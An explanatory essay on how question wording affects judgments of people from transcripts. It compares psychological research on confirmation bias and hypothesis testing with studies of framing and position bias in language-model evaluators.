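# Question wording and the judgment of people from transcripts: human evidence and language-model evaluators

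## What does it mean for a question to change a judgment of a person?

People often judge someone from a record of what that person said. A recruiter reads an interview transcript, or a clinician reviews a patient's answers, and gives a verdict, such as a yes or no or a score out of ten. Here, the person being judged is the target, and whoever gives the verdict is the judge. The judge may be a human or a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to text. A language model in that role is a model judge. Question framing is the wording of the request for a verdict, with the evidence held fixed. Psychologists have studied how wording affects people for decades, and computer scientists have more recently begun to run similar tests on models.

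This matters now because organizations have language models score interviews and conversations that people used to score. Olivier Sibony, who teaches decision-making, argued in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that algorithms remove the scatter from human judgment. But a machinist who writes as Corbinuw reported in *How Grok's flattery offended me and how that led to a pilot* that, in a small pilot study, wording changed models' judgments more than people's.

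### One transcript, several requests

In an invented case, a woman has applied for a job at a museum's front desk, and the judge has the transcript of her half-hour interview. She runs a monthly quiz night for about forty people. She left her sister's wedding party early because the noise tired her. She puts off phoning strangers, and in her last job she took half a year to start eating lunch with her colleagues. In the interview she talks freely and makes two jokes. Below the transcript, somebody writes one of four requests: "Is she outgoing?", "Is she shy?", "Why is she so shy?", or "Grade her as harshly as you can."

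Researchers have used the word "framing" for differences of all these sorts, which is unfortunate, because a sensible judge should treat them differently.

The strictest case compares two equivalent wordings. "Is she outgoing?" and "Is she not outgoing?" are equivalent because the correct answer to one fixes the correct answer to the other. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested model judges with pairs like this, asking whether a text was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic. They count a pair as inconsistent when the two answers contradict each other. One of their examples concerns a reply to a request for a phishing email, a fake message meant to trick people out of their passwords. The model judge answered yes both when asked whether the reply gave usable guidance for this and when asked whether it avoided giving any, so one of the answers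 must be wrong, whatever the reply said.

"Is she shy?", however, is not the denial of "Is she outgoing?", because plenty of people are neither. The two questions differ in their focal hypothesis, the possibility that a question names and so puts first. A judge could reasonably answer no to both about the museum applicant, or give her six out of ten for outgoing and three for shy. Even two yeses might be defensible, if she is at ease in front of a crowd and timid with one stranger. But the judge should not count the quiz night only when asked about being outgoing and the wedding party only when asked about shyness, since both facts bear on both questions. A difference between the two answers therefore does not by itself prove a mistake. To show one, an experimenter has to add something, such as the same rating scale for every judge at the end, whichever question came before it.

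The question "Why is she so shy?" presupposes that she is shy and asks only for the cause. *FramingQA* (2026), a test of how question wording affects language models, targets cases where a model reasons from a false assumption built into the question instead of checking it. The paper distinguishes this from social pressure, where a user pushes back after the model has already answered. A judge with a transcript can check the assumption, and a good judge will say that the evidence for shyness is mixed before explaining anything. The judge may also reasonably trust the asker, who may have met the woman, and explain her shyness on that basis. The explanation is then not an independent finding that she is shy, but someone who later sees it without the question could easily take it for one.

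An evaluator told to "grade her as harshly as you can" has been given a different task, and need not have changed its mind about her if it lowers the score. A lawyer can likewise write the case against a client and then the case for the same client without changing her mind. When Corbinuw asked a model to grade a dialogue like a teacher, it gave 9.5 out of 10, and when asked to be maximally critical, it gave 4. Some of that gap came from the model following the instruction. A harsh grader may raise the standard and dwell on faults, but may not invent them, and should normally rank two candidates in the same order as a lenient grader would.

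### When even equivalent wordings differ

Logic alone, then, requires an unchanged verdict only for equivalent wordings. Even then, a changed verdict may be reasonable, because a listener can learn something from which wording the speaker chose. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if the truth of each entails the truth of the other. They are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. A measuring cup with water at the halfway line is both half full and half empty, but speakers are more likely to call it half empty when it was full before, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that somebody has poured water out.

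Their examples concern how a thing is described, and the cases here concern how a verdict is requested, but the same argument applies. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that managers who have met the candidates ask a judge "Is she shy?" for 60% of the shy candidates and 30% of the others. A judge who thought a candidate was equally likely to be shy or not should, on hearing that question, move to odds of two to one in favor of shy, even before reading the transcript. If the question comes from a printed form, or an experimenter chose it by tossing a coin, its wording gives no information about the candidate. A judge who knows this should ignore the wording, but one who doesn't can be misled by the usually sensible habit of drawing inferences from it.

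Ordinary people seem to have some sense of this. McKenzie and colleagues described a doctor who could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of people or that 20% remain sick, and they showed participants a pie chart to make clear that the two statements were equivalent. Just over half still thought it was in the patient's interest to let the doctor's wording influence her.

Their second objection is that the demand for identical answers assumes a single best answer. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 with no exact figure in mind. If they say $12 under one description and $17 under another, neither figure is an error. Scores for people are often like this. A transcript may support any score from five to seven for how outgoing someone is, and a judge whose scores vary within that range has not misread it. This defense is of limited use in practice, though, because an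 employer who hires everybody above six needs to know why the same woman qualified under one wording and not under another.

Another problem is that, in English, "Is she not outgoing?" can sound like an invitation to agree that she is. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) discusses this problem with questions of the form "Is it not correct that...?", which a listener can hear as expecting a yes. The paper therefore also uses pairs such as "Is it true that...?" and "Is it false that...?", which are more neutral and symmetrical. For the museum applicant, "Is it false that she is outgoing?" would be a better counterpart, though a more awkward one. A judge who contradicts himself across a badly worded pair may only be responding to what the English implies.

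### Asking, reading and reporting

The wording of a question can affect a judgment at three stages. The earliest is the interview, where a question can change the evidence. An interviewer who wonders whether the woman is shy may ask her what she dislikes about noisy parties, and the transcript will then be full of dislikes.

The judge then reads the transcript and has to decide which answers matter and what the ambiguous ones mean. For example, she may have left the wedding because she was tired, or because she had run out of people she dared talk to. A judge with shyness in mind may assume the second reason without noticing that the first was possible.

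In the last stage, the report, the judge turns an impression into a word or a number. Two judges with the same impression can report it differently because one has a higher threshold for calling someone "outgoing". Some judges also tend to say yes whatever the question asks, which is called acquiescence. Researchers can detect this with pairs of questions in which yes to one means the same as no to the other. A consistent judge says yes exactly once per pair, so a judge who says yes more than half the time over many pairs is agreeing too readily. Hwang and colleagues base their measure of acquiescence on this share of yes answers.

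A person or model given a finished transcript only reads it and reports a judgment. This limits what we can learn about model judges from some of the best-known experiments on people, because the people in those experiments chose the questions. A judge given a finished transcript can't ask lopsided questions, but can still be misled if the interviewer asked them and the judge takes the answers at face value.

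It is hard to tell whether a question's wording changes how someone reads a transcript or only how they report their judgment. An experimenter can withhold the question until human participants have read and returned the transcript. The wording can then still affect what they remember and how they answer, but not how they first read it. A model usually still has the transcript in its context when it writes its judgment, so withholding the question is less effective at separating reading from reporting.

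### Steady and right

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, use a shooting range to explain two kinds of error. Teams of five friends share a rifle, and each friend fires one shot. If the sight is bent, a team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye. This error in a consistent direction is called bias. Another team's shots scatter widely around the bull's-eye in no consistent direction, and this scatter is called noise. From the back of the target, where the bull's-eye is not visible, a viewer can see the scatter just as clearly but cannot tell which of two tight clusters is nearer the middle.

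This is useful for judgments of people, because often nobody knows the true answer. No instrument can measure how outgoing the museum applicant is, but an employer can still give her transcript to ten recruiters and see how far their scores spread. Kahneman and colleagues report that interviewers differ widely about the same candidates. They also report that one person's judgments can vary from day to day. When software developers estimated the time for the same task on two separate days, their two estimates differed by 71% on average.

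Comparing equivalent wordings tells us a little more than how much the scores vary. If the average score is seven under one wording and five under the other, at least one of those averages is wrong by a point or more, whatever the truth about the woman, though we can't tell from the comparison which one.

Reliability is the extent to which verdicts repeat, either when the same judge returns to the same material or when different judges see it. Accuracy is closeness to the truth. People often confuse the two, which is especially easy with model judges because they can be so consistent. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models that had to pick the better of two written responses. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves, where 1 is perfect. Both also favored responses in one position, departing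 from an even split by about 12 and 19 percentage points. A judge that always chose whichever response came first would be perfectly reliable, but its verdicts would be useless for telling which response was better. Several larger models in the test showed almost no such bias, so it is a possibility to check for rather than a general property of models.

Sibony's case for algorithms rests on their consistency. He told McKinsey Quarterly that a machine has no moods and will give the same judgment for as long as the algorithm stays the same, though it might still be biased. For language models, consistency also depends on temperature, the setting that governs randomness. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, and as little as 70% of the time at temperature one. Sibony's claim and these tests both concern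 repeating the same request. A model could give the same score every time it receives a particular wording and still give ten different scores for ten wordings of the same question.

Whether a wording effect counts as bias or noise depends on who controls the wording. If a generous wording adds one point to every candidate's score and a harsh one subtracts a point, an employer who prints the generous wording on every form gets scores that are all a point too high, but the candidates stay in the right order. If each recruiter instead uses whichever version comes to mind, and the two are used equally often, the scores are right on average, but two equally good candidates can end up two points apart. The average squared error is one in both cases, but it is all bias in the first and all noise in the second. The noise can lead to the wrong hires by changing the candidates' order, while the bias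 can do so only if there is a fixed pass mark.

### One wording each, or all of them

Experimenters can measure a wording effect in two ways. In a between-subjects design, each judge sees one wording, and the experimenter compares the groups' average verdicts. In a within-subjects design, every judge answers every wording of the question.

The usual worry about within-subjects designs is that participants will guess the hypothesis. Lambdin and Shaffer (2009) tested this in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?* by giving 72 students both versions of three well-known problems and asking them to guess the hypothesis. In one problem, about a custody case, students chose which parent should get custody in one version and which should be denied it in the other. More than half of the specialists Lambdin and Shaffer polled expected the hypothesis of that problem to be completely transparent,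 but only 7% of the students guessed any part of it, under lenient marking.

A between-subjects design has a worse problem, at least for ratings, because the groups may use different standards of comparison. Lambdin and Shaffer describe a demonstration by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum in which one group rated how large the number 9 is, another group rated 221, and 9 got the higher rating. Presumably the first group compared 9 with other single digits and the second compared 221 with other three-digit numbers. If one group of judges rates how outgoing a woman is and another rates how shy she is, they may likewise be comparing her with different people.

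The main weakness of the within-subjects design is that people can remember their first answer, and Lambdin and Shaffer's figures suggest a bigger problem than their conclusion does. In another experiment, 89 students chose between a safe and a risky program against a disease, once with the outcomes described as lives saved and once as lives lost. Among first answers, 76% chose the safe program under "saved" and 27% under "lost", a gap of 49 points. Over all answers the gap was 28 points. Subtracting the first-answer counts from the totals gives a gap of only about 8 points among second answers (roughly 48% against 40%). The groups are small, but it looks as though many students carried their first choice over to the second question. A model can be given each wording in a fresh session, with no first answer to carry over, which isn't possible for a person in one sitting.

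In return, the within-subjects design shows how many individuals change their answers. When McKenzie and colleagues ran a version of the same disease problem, 71% of participants chose the safe option under one wording and 55% under the other, a net shift of 16 points. About 20% of participants individually showed a framing effect, so a few percent probably switched against the trend. In a between-subjects experiment, switches in opposite directions cancel out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue partly for this reason that between-subjects designs alone cannot accurately estimate the extent of framing effects on moral judgment.

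The remedy for a model is to ask under every wording and compare the answers. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, gives a formula for how wording affects two-way choices in moral dilemmas: P = σ((θ ± m)/s). P is the probability of a given choice, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. One can read θ as the model's underlying leaning, m as the push from the wording, which is positive under one version and negative under the other, and s as a scale for how sharply leanings turn into choices. If m and s are both 1, a model with a weak leaning of 0.5 makes the choice 82% of the time under one wording and 38% under the other. With a strong leaning of 4, the same push produces figures of 99% and 95%. If verdicts on people work the same way, a judge tested only on very outgoing or very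 shy targets will look almost immune to wording. The effect would be easier to see with a target like the museum applicant, with her quiz night and her unmade phone calls.

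## Do people pick questions that favor the trait they are testing for?

If the interviewer asks the museum applicant mostly about her dislikes, the transcript will be full of them. In the late 1970s Mark Snyder and William Swann, psychologists at the University of Minnesota, tested whether people choose questions that favor the trait they are testing for. Their results became the standard evidence that people testing a hypothesis about someone look for support for it.

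### The Minnesota experiments

In *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) reported four studies, all with women. In the first, they gave 58 undergraduates a card describing either extraverts, as outgoing, talkative and quick to make friends, or introverts, as shy, reserved and happier with a book than at a loud party. Each woman believed she would interview someone waiting in another room to find out how well the card fitted that person. She chose 12 questions to ask from a printed list of 26. The interview never happened, because the experimenters only wanted to see her choices.

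Nine undergraduates had sorted the list beforehand. Most of them agreed that 11 of the questions were the kind people ask someone they know is an extravert, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Ten were the kind people ask a known introvert, such as "What things do you dislike about loud parties?" The other five were neutral, including one about career goals and one about giving to charity.

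The women testing for extraversion chose more extravert questions and fewer introvert questions than the women testing for introversion did. Chance alone would produce either difference less than once in a thousand times. Burchell's (1986) doctoral thesis at Warwick, *Confirmation Bias and the Testing of Hypotheses about other People*, gives averages and ratios for the Minnesota studies that allow a rough estimate of the size of the slant. The women picked about seven extravert questions when testing for extraversion and about five when testing for introversion. Picking 12 questions at random from the list would also give about five extravert ones on average. So the women testing for introversion seem to have split their questions fairly evenly between the two traits, and only those testing for extraversion clearly favored one.

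The experimenters also varied how much reason the women had to believe the card. Some heard that it summarized a personality test the target had taken the week before, while others heard only that it described a familiar type of person. This made no noticeable difference to the questions they chose, so the slant did not depend on believing the card.

In the second study, 40 women chose their questions in advance and then interviewed 40 others over microphones and headphones. The interviewers again favored questions that fit the type they were testing for, and listeners who heard only the answers rated the interviewees as somewhat more like that type.

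Snyder and Swann then tried to remove the slant. They told 30 women that their target belonged to a sorority of 30 members. Some women heard that 23 of the members were extraverts, and the others heard that only seven were. All of them were to test whether the target was an extravert. In Snyder and Swann's analysis, the two groups chose much the same questions. Burchell later compared the groups with a more sensitive test. The women who were told that 23 members were extraverts chose 6.93 extravert questions on average, and the others chose 6.07. This difference is barely statistically significant in a test that looks only for a change in that direction, and it is not significant in a test that looks for a change in either direction. The manipulation may also have been too weak. The women who heard that only seven members were extraverts still rated the likelihood that the target was an extravert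 at 3.8 on average on a six-point scale, slightly above the middle.

In their last study, Snyder and Swann offered $25 for the set of questions that would reveal the most about the target, but another 30 women still favored questions that matched the trait they were testing for. Only two of them planned to ask equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions.

Burchell says that Snyder and a colleague, Campbell, later rewrote the cards to describe evidence against the hypothesis as well as for it, but this failed too. Snyder reported a success in 1982, but it took a lot of coaching.

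### What the list left out

A question about what someone dislikes about loud parties assumes a dislike and asks only for details. Even someone who loves loud parties might mention the queue for the bathroom. Extraverts and introverts can both answer, so the answer does little to tell them apart. The obvious alternative is to ask whether the person likes loud parties at all.

Snyder and Swann's raters picked out questions suited to people whose personality the asker already knew. This was a problem because the questions were meant to discover that personality. Burchell had two judges sort the same list into five categories. They put half the list into the two categories for questions that assume the target has one trait or the other.

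Burchell suspects that people given a list like this may simply match the topic, picking questions about extraversion because the task is about extraversion. If so, the women in the Minnesota experiments were keeping to the subject. The experiments could not show whether people would pass up an informative question to get a supportive answer, because the list did not make them choose between the two.

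### Lists with better questions

Other psychologists built lists of questions that varied in diagnosticity, which is how well the answer to a question separates one hypothesis from its alternative. A question has high diagnosticity if nearly all extraverts and hardly any introverts would say yes to it, and none if both groups would be equally likely to say yes.

Bassok and Trope (1984), in *People's strategies for testing hypotheses about another's personality*, ran two studies in which participants again prepared to test whether someone was an extravert or an introvert. Participants read a description of the trait under test, of its opposite, or of both. Some of the questions on their list concerned the trait under test and others concerned its opposite, and both kinds included strong (highly diagnostic) and weak versions. Someone trying to confirm the trait should care more about a question's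 topic than its strength. Participants preferred strong questions whichever description they had read, but they favored questions about the trait under test only when they had read about that trait alone.

Every woman in the first Minnesota study had a card describing only one type, and this was the only situation in which Bassok and Trope found the preference. Snyder and Campbell's rewritten cards made no difference, which is a little puzzling. But those cards mixed both kinds of evidence into a single profile, which may have brought the opposite type to mind less than a separate description would have.

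Trope and Bassok argued in 1982 that people want diagnostic answers more than confirming ones. Burchell cites a 1983 paper of theirs in which the search for diagnostic answers accounted for more of people's choices than the search for confirming ones. Skov and Sherman (1986) and Devine, Hirt and Gehrke (1990) also let people choose between questions of high and low diagnosticity. In studies like these, people usually show a strong preference for diagnostic questions and a weaker one for questions about the named trait.

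Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues (2012), in *Confirming expectations in asymmetric and symmetric social hypothesis testing*, count both of those papers among the evidence for a positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis by looking for the features one would expect if it were true. For instance, an interviewer might ask "Do you enjoy making new acquaintances?" to find out whether someone is an extravert. This is a fair test if the interviewer takes a no seriously, since a no would count against extraversion. How much each answer should count depends on probabilities, regardless of which answer the interviewer hoped for.

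### Questions in people's own words

Most interviewers aren't given a list of 26 questions to choose from, so Burchell asked 40 students to write nine questions each and mixed these with the Minnesota list before the two judges sorted them. Only 2.8% of the students' questions, or about ten out of 360, assumed that the target had the trait. The judges agreed on only 70% of the questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 2.8% and 50% is too wide for that to matter.

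Students' choice of topics still leaned toward the trait they were testing for, but the groups differed mainly in how many questions they wrote on introvert themes. Students testing for introversion wrote roughly two such questions, and students testing for extraversion wrote fewer than one. Both groups wrote around two questions on extravert themes. More than half of the questions were neutral, meaning they were open-ended, offered a choice between the two traits, or had nothing to do with either. Students who had read about both types wrote more neutral questions than students who had read about one (5.9 against 4.8 out of nine), which fits Bassok and Trope's result.

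Burchell then put questions that assume the trait back on a list. A third of its 48 questions assumed extraversion or introversion, and 40 Open University students chose eight each. About 32% of their choices assumed a trait, almost exactly the share expected from random choice. So people hardly ever write such questions, but they don't seem to avoid them when someone else has written them. Some students chose questions with no bearing on personality, such as one about Margaret Thatcher, and said these would get the target talking.

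In this experiment the slant toward the named trait was too weak to distinguish from chance. Burchell attributes this to experience, since many of these students were older and had interviewed job applicants. Sackett ran the same kind of experiment with professional campus recruiters in 1982 and also found that the hypothesis had no effect on their choices. These findings are a reason for caution in applying the Minnesota results to hiring.

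Swann replied to critics of the 1978 paper with new experiments at the University of Texas. In *Confirmatory Search Strategies in Social Interaction*, Swann and Giuliano (1987) had 49 students write five questions to test for dominance or submissiveness, and five more to test for extraversion or introversion. Judges classified each question by what a yes would suggest about the person answering. The averages below leave out questions that were irrelevant or gave both traits an equal chance.

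| Trait under test | Yes suggests dominance or extraversion | Yes suggests submissiveness or introversion |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Submissiveness | 2.40 | 1.04 |
| Extraversion | 3.52 | 0.52 |
| Introversion | 2.25 | 0.83 |

Students wrote more questions about a trait when they were testing for it, as Swann and Giuliano predicted, and the two conclude that people search for confirmation even without a list. But students testing for introversion wrote nearly three times as many questions about extraversion as about introversion, which is hard to explain if they were seeking yes answers that would confirm introversion. The trait under test affected their questions, but less than a general preference for asking about the more outgoing or forceful side. Swann and Giuliano suggest that such questions may seem more informative or may be more comfortable to ask.

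Burchell's results conflict with Swann and Giuliano's less than they seem to, because the two count different things. When someone testing for extraversion asks "Do you like parties?", the question is confirmatory by Swann and Giuliano's definition but fair by Burchell's. Swann and Giuliano grant that none of their students' questions restricted the target's answers as much as the Minnesota questions did. Their students would ask whether someone was inclined to liven up a party, not how she would do it. By their count, theirs was the third study in which people writing their own questions had favored the named trait. One other study had found an unreliable tendency in that direction, and one had found no such tendency.

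They suspected that people ask questions that assume a trait when they are already fairly sure the person has it. To test this, they told 68 students that the target had taken a personality test, and described the test either as extremely accurate or as "wrong almost as often as it is right." The students then chose eight questions from a list of 20. Those who trusted the test chose, on average, 4.7 questions about the named trait and 3.3 about its opposite, and especially favored questions that assumed the trait. Those who distrusted it split their choices almost evenly. This even split is hard to reconcile with the 1978 paper, where women with no reason to believe the card slanted their questions as much as the others. Perhaps hearing that a test is nearly worthless makes people more careful than hearing nothing about the evidence. In a similar, earlier test with the 48-question list, Burchell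 found that students with reason to believe the target was an extravert chose more questions assuming extraversion (2.4 against 1.4), but found no comparable effect for introversion.

Swann and Giuliano's last experiment examined the distinction between confirming and diagnostic questions. Fifty-six students wrote questions to test for either extraversion or introversion, then rated on a five-point scale how much they could learn from a person's answers to six questions from the Minnesota list. Students testing for extraversion rated the extravert questions 4.18 and the introvert questions 3.72. Students testing for introversion rated them 3.63 and 4.13. Swann and Giuliano infer that it is not very useful to say people prefer diagnostic questions to confirming ones, because people often see the two as the same.

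That is a good explanation of why someone who wants the truth might still choose lopsided questions, but it goes too far. Bassok and Trope's participants could evidently tell strong questions from weak ones when a list contained both. The six questions in Texas came from a list without that contrast built in, so the students had little chance to show whether they would recognize a better question.

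### Once the interview starts

Interviewers can also shift away from questions that favor the trait they are testing for as they hear the answers. In one of Burchell's experiments, 40 interviewers questioned their targets face to face, picking nine questions one at a time from a list of 18. Half the questions on the list were extravert and half introvert. Interviewers testing for extraversion asked an average of 4.8 extravert questions, and those testing for introversion asked about 4.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the first four questions, 59% favored the trait being tested for, compared with 46% of the last five.

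Burchell then gave the same 18 questions to 32 women who had to choose before the interview began. The slant came back. Those testing for extraversion chose 5.75 extravert questions on average, and those testing for introversion chose 4.13. Burchell concludes that meeting the target removes the slant, but the evidence for this is only suggestive. The two experiments used different students at different universities, and by a rough calculation from the published figures, the difference between their results is just short of statistical significance.

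Leyens (1989), in *Another look at confirmatory strategies during a real interview*, found the opposite in two experiments. Interviewers slanted their questions more when they were talking to someone than when they were only preparing to. So it is unclear whether a live conversation increases or reduces the slant. Leyens did agree with Burchell that the more slanted questions come early.

Burchell also noticed interviewers correcting the questions as they spoke. One began to ask in what situations the target wished to be more outgoing, then stopped and asked whether the target ever wished for that. The interviewer asked about the situations only after the target said yes. The printed question assumed that the target had this wish, and the interviewer apparently felt a need to check.

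The lopsided questions do not seem to have misled the women who chose them in advance. After the interviews, the women filled in a personality questionnaire as they thought the target would. The average extraversion score was 10.9 out of 24 whichever trait they had been testing for. On a second measure, the targets tested for introversion scored slightly more extraverted, but the difference was not reliable. With only 32 interviewers, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

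### Matching questions as good manners

An interview is a meeting between two people as well as a way to get information. In *Confirmation bias as a social skill*, Dardenne and Leyens (1995) defended matching questions on social grounds. These questions ask about the trait the interviewer has in mind, and they can show that the interviewer has paid attention. An interviewer who has heard that the museum applicant runs a quiz night will probably have a warmer conversation by asking about it than by asking when she last felt left out.

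Related experiments give this some support. In four experiments in *Mood and positive testing in social interaction*, by Dardenne, Dumont and colleagues, happy people chose more matching questions than sad people did, partly because they were more eager to get along with the person they were about to meet. In *Why and under what circumstances is a hypothesis-consistent testing strategy preferred*, by Leyens, Dardenne and Fiske, observers rated matching and diagnostic questions as especially informative when the aim was to form an impression of someone. When the aim was to verify an impression, they instead gave high ratings to leading questions, which presuppose or invite a particular answer.

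People may also avoid questions they would feel uncomfortable asking. Burchell asked eight people how they would feel about putting each of the 48 questions to a stranger, and they were least comfortable with the ones that assumed introversion. Students tended to choose the questions rated more comfortable, although the correlation was weak (0.28). This may partly explain why introvert questions are unpopular even with people who are testing for introversion.

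Politeness explains some of the slant in the questions, but the transcript is still unbalanced. An applicant may enjoy an interview that dwells on her quiz night, but an employer who reads the transcript later will learn little about the wedding party.

### What is left of the effect

No one seems to have run a preregistered replication of the Minnesota experiments, with predictions and analysis publicly fixed beforehand. In *Positive test strategies and confirmation bias in social assessment*, Janzen, Oswald and colleagues (2018) suspected that the original result came from how Snyder and Swann ran the study, and repeated it with questions that participants wrote themselves. They presented this work only as a fifteen-minute talk. The older experiments were small, most with 30 to 80 students, and several of Burchell's conclusions rest on finding no effect in samples of that size.

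The task has become a standard instrument. *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias* (2024) adapted it, along with two classic reasoning tasks, to compare how prone 200 people were to confirmation bias. One version of the task, the *Confirmation bias interviewee personality task*, still includes an item that asks people to recall a time when their shyness made them seem aloof. A participant's score is the number of questions they choose about the named trait. A high score could mean that the participant wants to be proved right, or only that they kept to the topic.

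Even allowing for the objections, people prefer to ask about the trait they are testing for, though less strongly when better questions are available. Rusconi and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment by Evett, Devine and others in which 67.6% of participants selected questions where a yes would support the hypothesis. More than 90% expected answers that would support it, whichever kind of question they had picked. Rusconi and colleagues found a weaker tendency to expect support when 83 students chose questions about traits such as honesty and rigidity. The students expected a supporting answer to 71% of the questions where yes and no were about equally likely and equally informative. For questions where one answer was rarer but more informative, like "Are you always the life of the party?", the figure was just under 60%.

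## When do one-sided questions lead to a wrong conclusion?

An interviewer who asks the museum applicant only one-sided questions, about parties, friends and jokes, may still judge her correctly, because she can answer no. Whether such questions lead to a wrong conclusion depends on what they leave out and how much weight the interviewer gives each answer.

### Looking where you expect a hit

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would say whether each one fitted. People tended to guess something like "going up by two" and to try sets such as 6, 8, 10. These sets fitted, so people grew confident, but they were usually wrong because the rule was any increasing numbers. Only a set they expected to fail, such as 2, 4, 7, could have exposed the mistake. Wason concluded that people look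 for confirmation.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, replied that this depends on how the guess happens to overlap with the truth. Wason had deliberately picked a case where trying expected hits could never work. Other rules would have given a different result:

| The guess "going up by two" is... | Example of the true rule | Tests that can expose the error |
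|---|---|---|
| too narrow | Any increasing numbers | Only sets expected to fail |
| too broad | Consecutive even numbers | Only sets expected to fit |
| partly right | Any three even numbers | Both kinds |
| entirely wrong | Impossible here, since 2, 4, 6 fits both | Any set expected to fit, and some expected to fail |
| correct | Going up by two | None, as there is no error |

Someone testing a guess can't know which row they are in, but they may have a rough idea of how common the thing they are predicting is. That is often enough to choose a test. Suppose 20 of the museum's 100 applicants would do the job well, and a manager picks 20 people. If 12 of them are good, the other eight are mistakes, and eight good applicants are among the 80 the manager rejected. Checking on someone the manager picked reveals a mistake 40% of the time, compared with 10% for someone the manager rejected.

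When a guess covers about as many cases as the truth does, and p is the share of true cases, the error rate among expected hits is (1 − p)/p times the error rate among expected misses, or four times when p is 0.2. So if fewer than half the cases are true, checking expected hits is the better way to find out that the guess is wrong. Klayman and Ha think most hypotheses people care about meet this condition. But checking only expected hits will never find the eight good applicants who were turned away, and a selection panel can seldom learn how the people it rejected would have done.

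They apply the same analysis to personality. Here the truth is the set of everything characteristic of the person, and the guess "she is an extravert" covers the things characteristic of extraverts. Asking about those things is a positive test. Positive tests can mislead when the guess is too narrow, as in the table's first row. An interviewer who asked the museum applicant only about her extravert side could get a yes every time and never hear about the wedding party or the unmade phone calls.

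Klayman and Ha attribute the Minnesota results to the uninformative questions on the list rather than to positive testing itself. They also cite a 1983 experiment by Trope and Bassok, in which people favored positive questions only when the trait was described as extreme, such as "extremely polite" rather than "on the polite side." Positive tests should work best for extreme traits because fewer people have them. The experiment may mean that people sense this, but Klayman and Ha call the evidence only suggestive.

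### One-sided questions and one-sided conclusions

Researchers have used "confirmation bias" to mean many different things, so a strict definition helps. In *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, McKenzie uses the term only for testing or evaluating a hypothesis in a way that systematically produces too much confidence in it. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson says people do this unwittingly.

By this definition, a preference for positive questions is not a bias on its own. McKenzie argues that a slanted choice of questions wastes effort, because better questions may go unasked, but doesn't mislead anyone who allows for the slant when weighing the answers. Letting existing beliefs influence how one treats new evidence is not always a mistake either. Someone who hears that the earth is shaped like a cone should doubt the speaker before doubting that the earth is round. McKenzie thinks the clearest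 cases of confirmation bias occur when a habit in asking questions combines with a habit in weighing answers.

### What an answer is worth

The standard measure of an answer's weight is the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of getting that answer if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the alternative is true:

LR(answer) = P(answer | extravert) / P(answer | introvert)

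The odds after an answer equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged, so the answer carries no information.

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of people are extraverts and half are introverts, and that 90% of extraverts and 60% of introverts say yes when asked "Do you enjoy parties?" Out of 100 extraverts and 100 introverts, 150 people say yes, and 90 of them are extraverts, so a yes raises the probability that someone is an extravert from 0.50 to 0.60. Of the 50 people who say no, only 10 are extraverts, so a no lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.20.

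The likelihood ratio is 1.5 for a yes and 0.25 for a no, or four to one in favor of introvert. A no is much stronger evidence, but it is rarer. Three quarters of people say yes, which raises the interviewer's confidence that they are extraverts by 10 points, and one quarter say no, which lowers it by 30, so the changes cancel out on average. An interviewer who knows the rates and asks many people the question will be 50% confident on average that they are extraverts, which is the correct share. Average confidence will match the correct share for any question, however one-sided, as long as the interviewer uses the right rates.

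An interviewer choosing between questions doesn't yet know the answers, so the likelihood ratios have to be averaged. Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996), in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*, use a measure from Trope and Bassok called the expected likelihood ratio:

ELR = P(yes) × LR(yes) + P(no) × LR(no)

Ratios below one are first inverted, so that strong evidence counts equally in either direction. The party question then scores 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 4, or about 2.1. A question that both types answer alike scores one, the lowest possible value. If 90% of extraverts but only 20% of introverts say they like starting conversations with strangers, that question scores about 6.1. McKenzie instead averages the logarithms of the ratios, so that a very rare but very telling answer doesn't dominate the result.

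To judge how well a question distinguishes two possibilities, people need to know how common a given answer is under each, and they often fail to look for the second figure. Doherty and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment in which 65 advanced medical students considered a patient with a fever and a rash, who had one of two invented diseases. The students knew that 84% of people with the first disease get the rash, and they could uncover one more figure. The only useful one was the percentage of people with the second disease who get it. Only 11 of the 65 chose the useful figure on both of two such problems. When an experimenter shows people both figures side by side, they generally pick good questions. An interviewer has no such display, and may know many extraverts who love parties without having wondered how many introverts do.

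### When people say yes too readily

Acquiescence can affect the interviewee as well as the human or model judge. Suppose that half of the people who would have said no to the party question now say yes, perhaps to be agreeable. The yes rate rises from 90% to 95% among extraverts and from 60% to 80% among introverts. A no is as informative as before, because extraverts are still a quarter as likely as introverts to give one, but a yes now implies a probability of only 0.54 that the person is an extravert.

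An interviewer who still moves to 0.60 after every yes will be too confident. The interviewer's average estimate over many people is now 55% instead of the correct 50%, and the error grows with repetition. If a woman says yes to five questions like this one, the interviewer will be 88% sure that she is an extravert. The correct figure would be 70% if the answers were independent among people of the same type. It should be lower still, because saying yes is partly a personal habit, and someone who has agreed four times out of politeness will probably do it again.

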